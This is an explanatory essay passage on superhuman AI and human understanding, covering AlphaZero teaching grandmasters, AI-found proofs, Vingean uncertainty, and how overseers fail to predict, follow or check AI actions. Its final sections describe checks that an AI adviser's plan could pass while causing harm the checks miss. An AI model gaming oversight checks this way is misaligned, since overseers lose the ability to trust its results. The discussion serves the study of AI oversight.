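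Most of these candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first used example positions to try to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, then tested that version on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because human games accounted for those concepts at least as well as AlphaZero's own games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

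Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried to find the best moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles and, without ever having the concepts explained in words, tried new puzzles based on them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
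| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each round had 12 or 16 puzzles, so this comes to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

In one of the puzzles, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which tempts the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the good square. The pawn move weakens the king's defence, and in one continuation this lets AlphaZero give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle missed AlphaZero's idea in all four examples of the concept, but found it in two out of four new ones after studying the analysis. With another concept, valuing space above material, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and missed one afterwards.

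The study had no control group, so we don't know how much the grandmasters would have improved from practice alone. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and they sometimes mentioned that move but then chose another. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games.

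The results still give Deutsch some support, because the best human players could learn at least some ideas they hadn't found themselves. These ideas often combined familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. But the researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so the trial can't show that everything AlphaZero has learned is teachable. Some of the discarded concepts may have been too hard to teach, though much of what was discarded was probably noise or applied to only one position. AlphaZero also calculates far more than people can, and teaching can't give them that capacity.

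### Understanding AI proofs

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives faster methods for two famous problems, for which many researchers had thought large speedups impossible. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and found further uses for it.

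They could do this partly because the algorithm uses familiar techniques. It modifies a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers to skip work needed only for entries that aren't required. The authors had tried similar approaches with different formulas and failed.

Later that month, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler version with smaller speedups. Each entry in their small example is a sum of two products, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. They set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, choose any numbers for the x's and y's, and use the following identity, where the sum covers j = 1, 2 and 3:

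Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

If the p's are 2 and 3, the q's are 4 and 5, and every x and y is 1, the left side is 14 + 22 − 7 − 6 = 23, which is also 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the general formula in a few minutes. Its purpose is harder to see, since it replaces two multiplications with seven. But the x's and y's can be anything, so one can choose them to make many entries use the same products. Six of the seven are shared in this way. In a large enough table, each entry then needs little more than one multiplication instead of two.

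Checking the formula shows a reader that it is true, but only the remark about sharing explains its purpose. Karingula and Lovett found their simpler proof with the help of many AI agents, so AI can make proofs easier to follow as well as produce them.

People don't always fully understand the proofs that AI finds. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that an AI model discovered and Lean has checked. The paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library verified a proof of that hypothesis in November. Someone who can't follow either proof can still be confident that the theorem is true, as long as people have checked that the statement given to Lean is the one they meant.

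For many mathematicians, a correct solution isn't enough. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, hold that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, others would spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements so quickly that nobody does this work.

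Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that human mathematics had already outgrown individual mathematicians. The classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. He is right that understanding has long been selective. But for the older theorems, somebody usually understood each part. An AI proof may have parts that nobody has ever understood, perhaps only because nobody has spent the time. No one has shown that these parts are beyond human understanding.

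### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." If an author could work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do, the author would be that clever too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, built on this idea. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. If we could predict every move Deep Blue would make, we could play as well as it does by making those moves. We can't, but we can confidently predict that it will beat us. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of their outcome.

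Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, we write down how likely we think each move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, we assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but we expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If we give Deep Blue's actual choice a 40% chance each time, RandomBlue will match Deep Blue for 40 moves in a row about once in ten million billion games.

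A move we thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something we missed, and our prospects are worse than we thought.

*Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport. The passenger may not know which way the friend will turn at any junction, but can predict where they will end up because they know where the friend wants to go. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote it. If we don't know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, we can expect it to succeed without knowing whether we'll like the result. Even if we know the goal, we may object to the means. For example, an adviser told to defend the currency might prevent people from taking their savings out of the country.

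### Failing to predict, to follow and to check

Overseers who can't *predict* a system's actions are like a patient with a good surgeon. They can't approve every action in advance, but they can decide what the system is for, limit what it can access, and require it to stop before doing anything irreversible. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to an agent that builds a more capable successor and has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Because trust has to be based on the design, this kind of oversight is weaker if nobody understands how the system works.

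People fail to *follow* an action when they can't see why it was right even after the system has explained it. They may still be able to check the result, for instance by running Lean on a proof or testing whether an attack on a cipher recovers the key. They may also be able to divide up the checking. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read the 43.1 million lines of the proof that Axiom's agents wrote, but a thousand people could do it in three weeks. They might then know that every line is correct without any of them understanding the whole proof.

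However, overseers who can't follow a plan may not notice what their checks leave out. The minister could have a computer test whether a plan keeps inflation below 10%, and the plan might pass by making fuel unaffordable in ways that the official price index misses. If she could follow the reasoning, she might spot this. She doesn't have to understand all of it, as long as she can ask about any step and test the answer against something she knows.

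Failing to *check* is the most serious, because people then can't tell a brilliant plan from a bad one. If the minister can follow a plan but can't test it, she can at least look for mistaken assumptions. If she can do neither, she has little to go on except the adviser's past record, and a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. An adviser that makes a disastrous mistake in 1% of its decisions still has a 5% chance of making 300 decisions in a row without one. The record also covers only decisions whose results somebody was able to judge, which may have been the easier ones.
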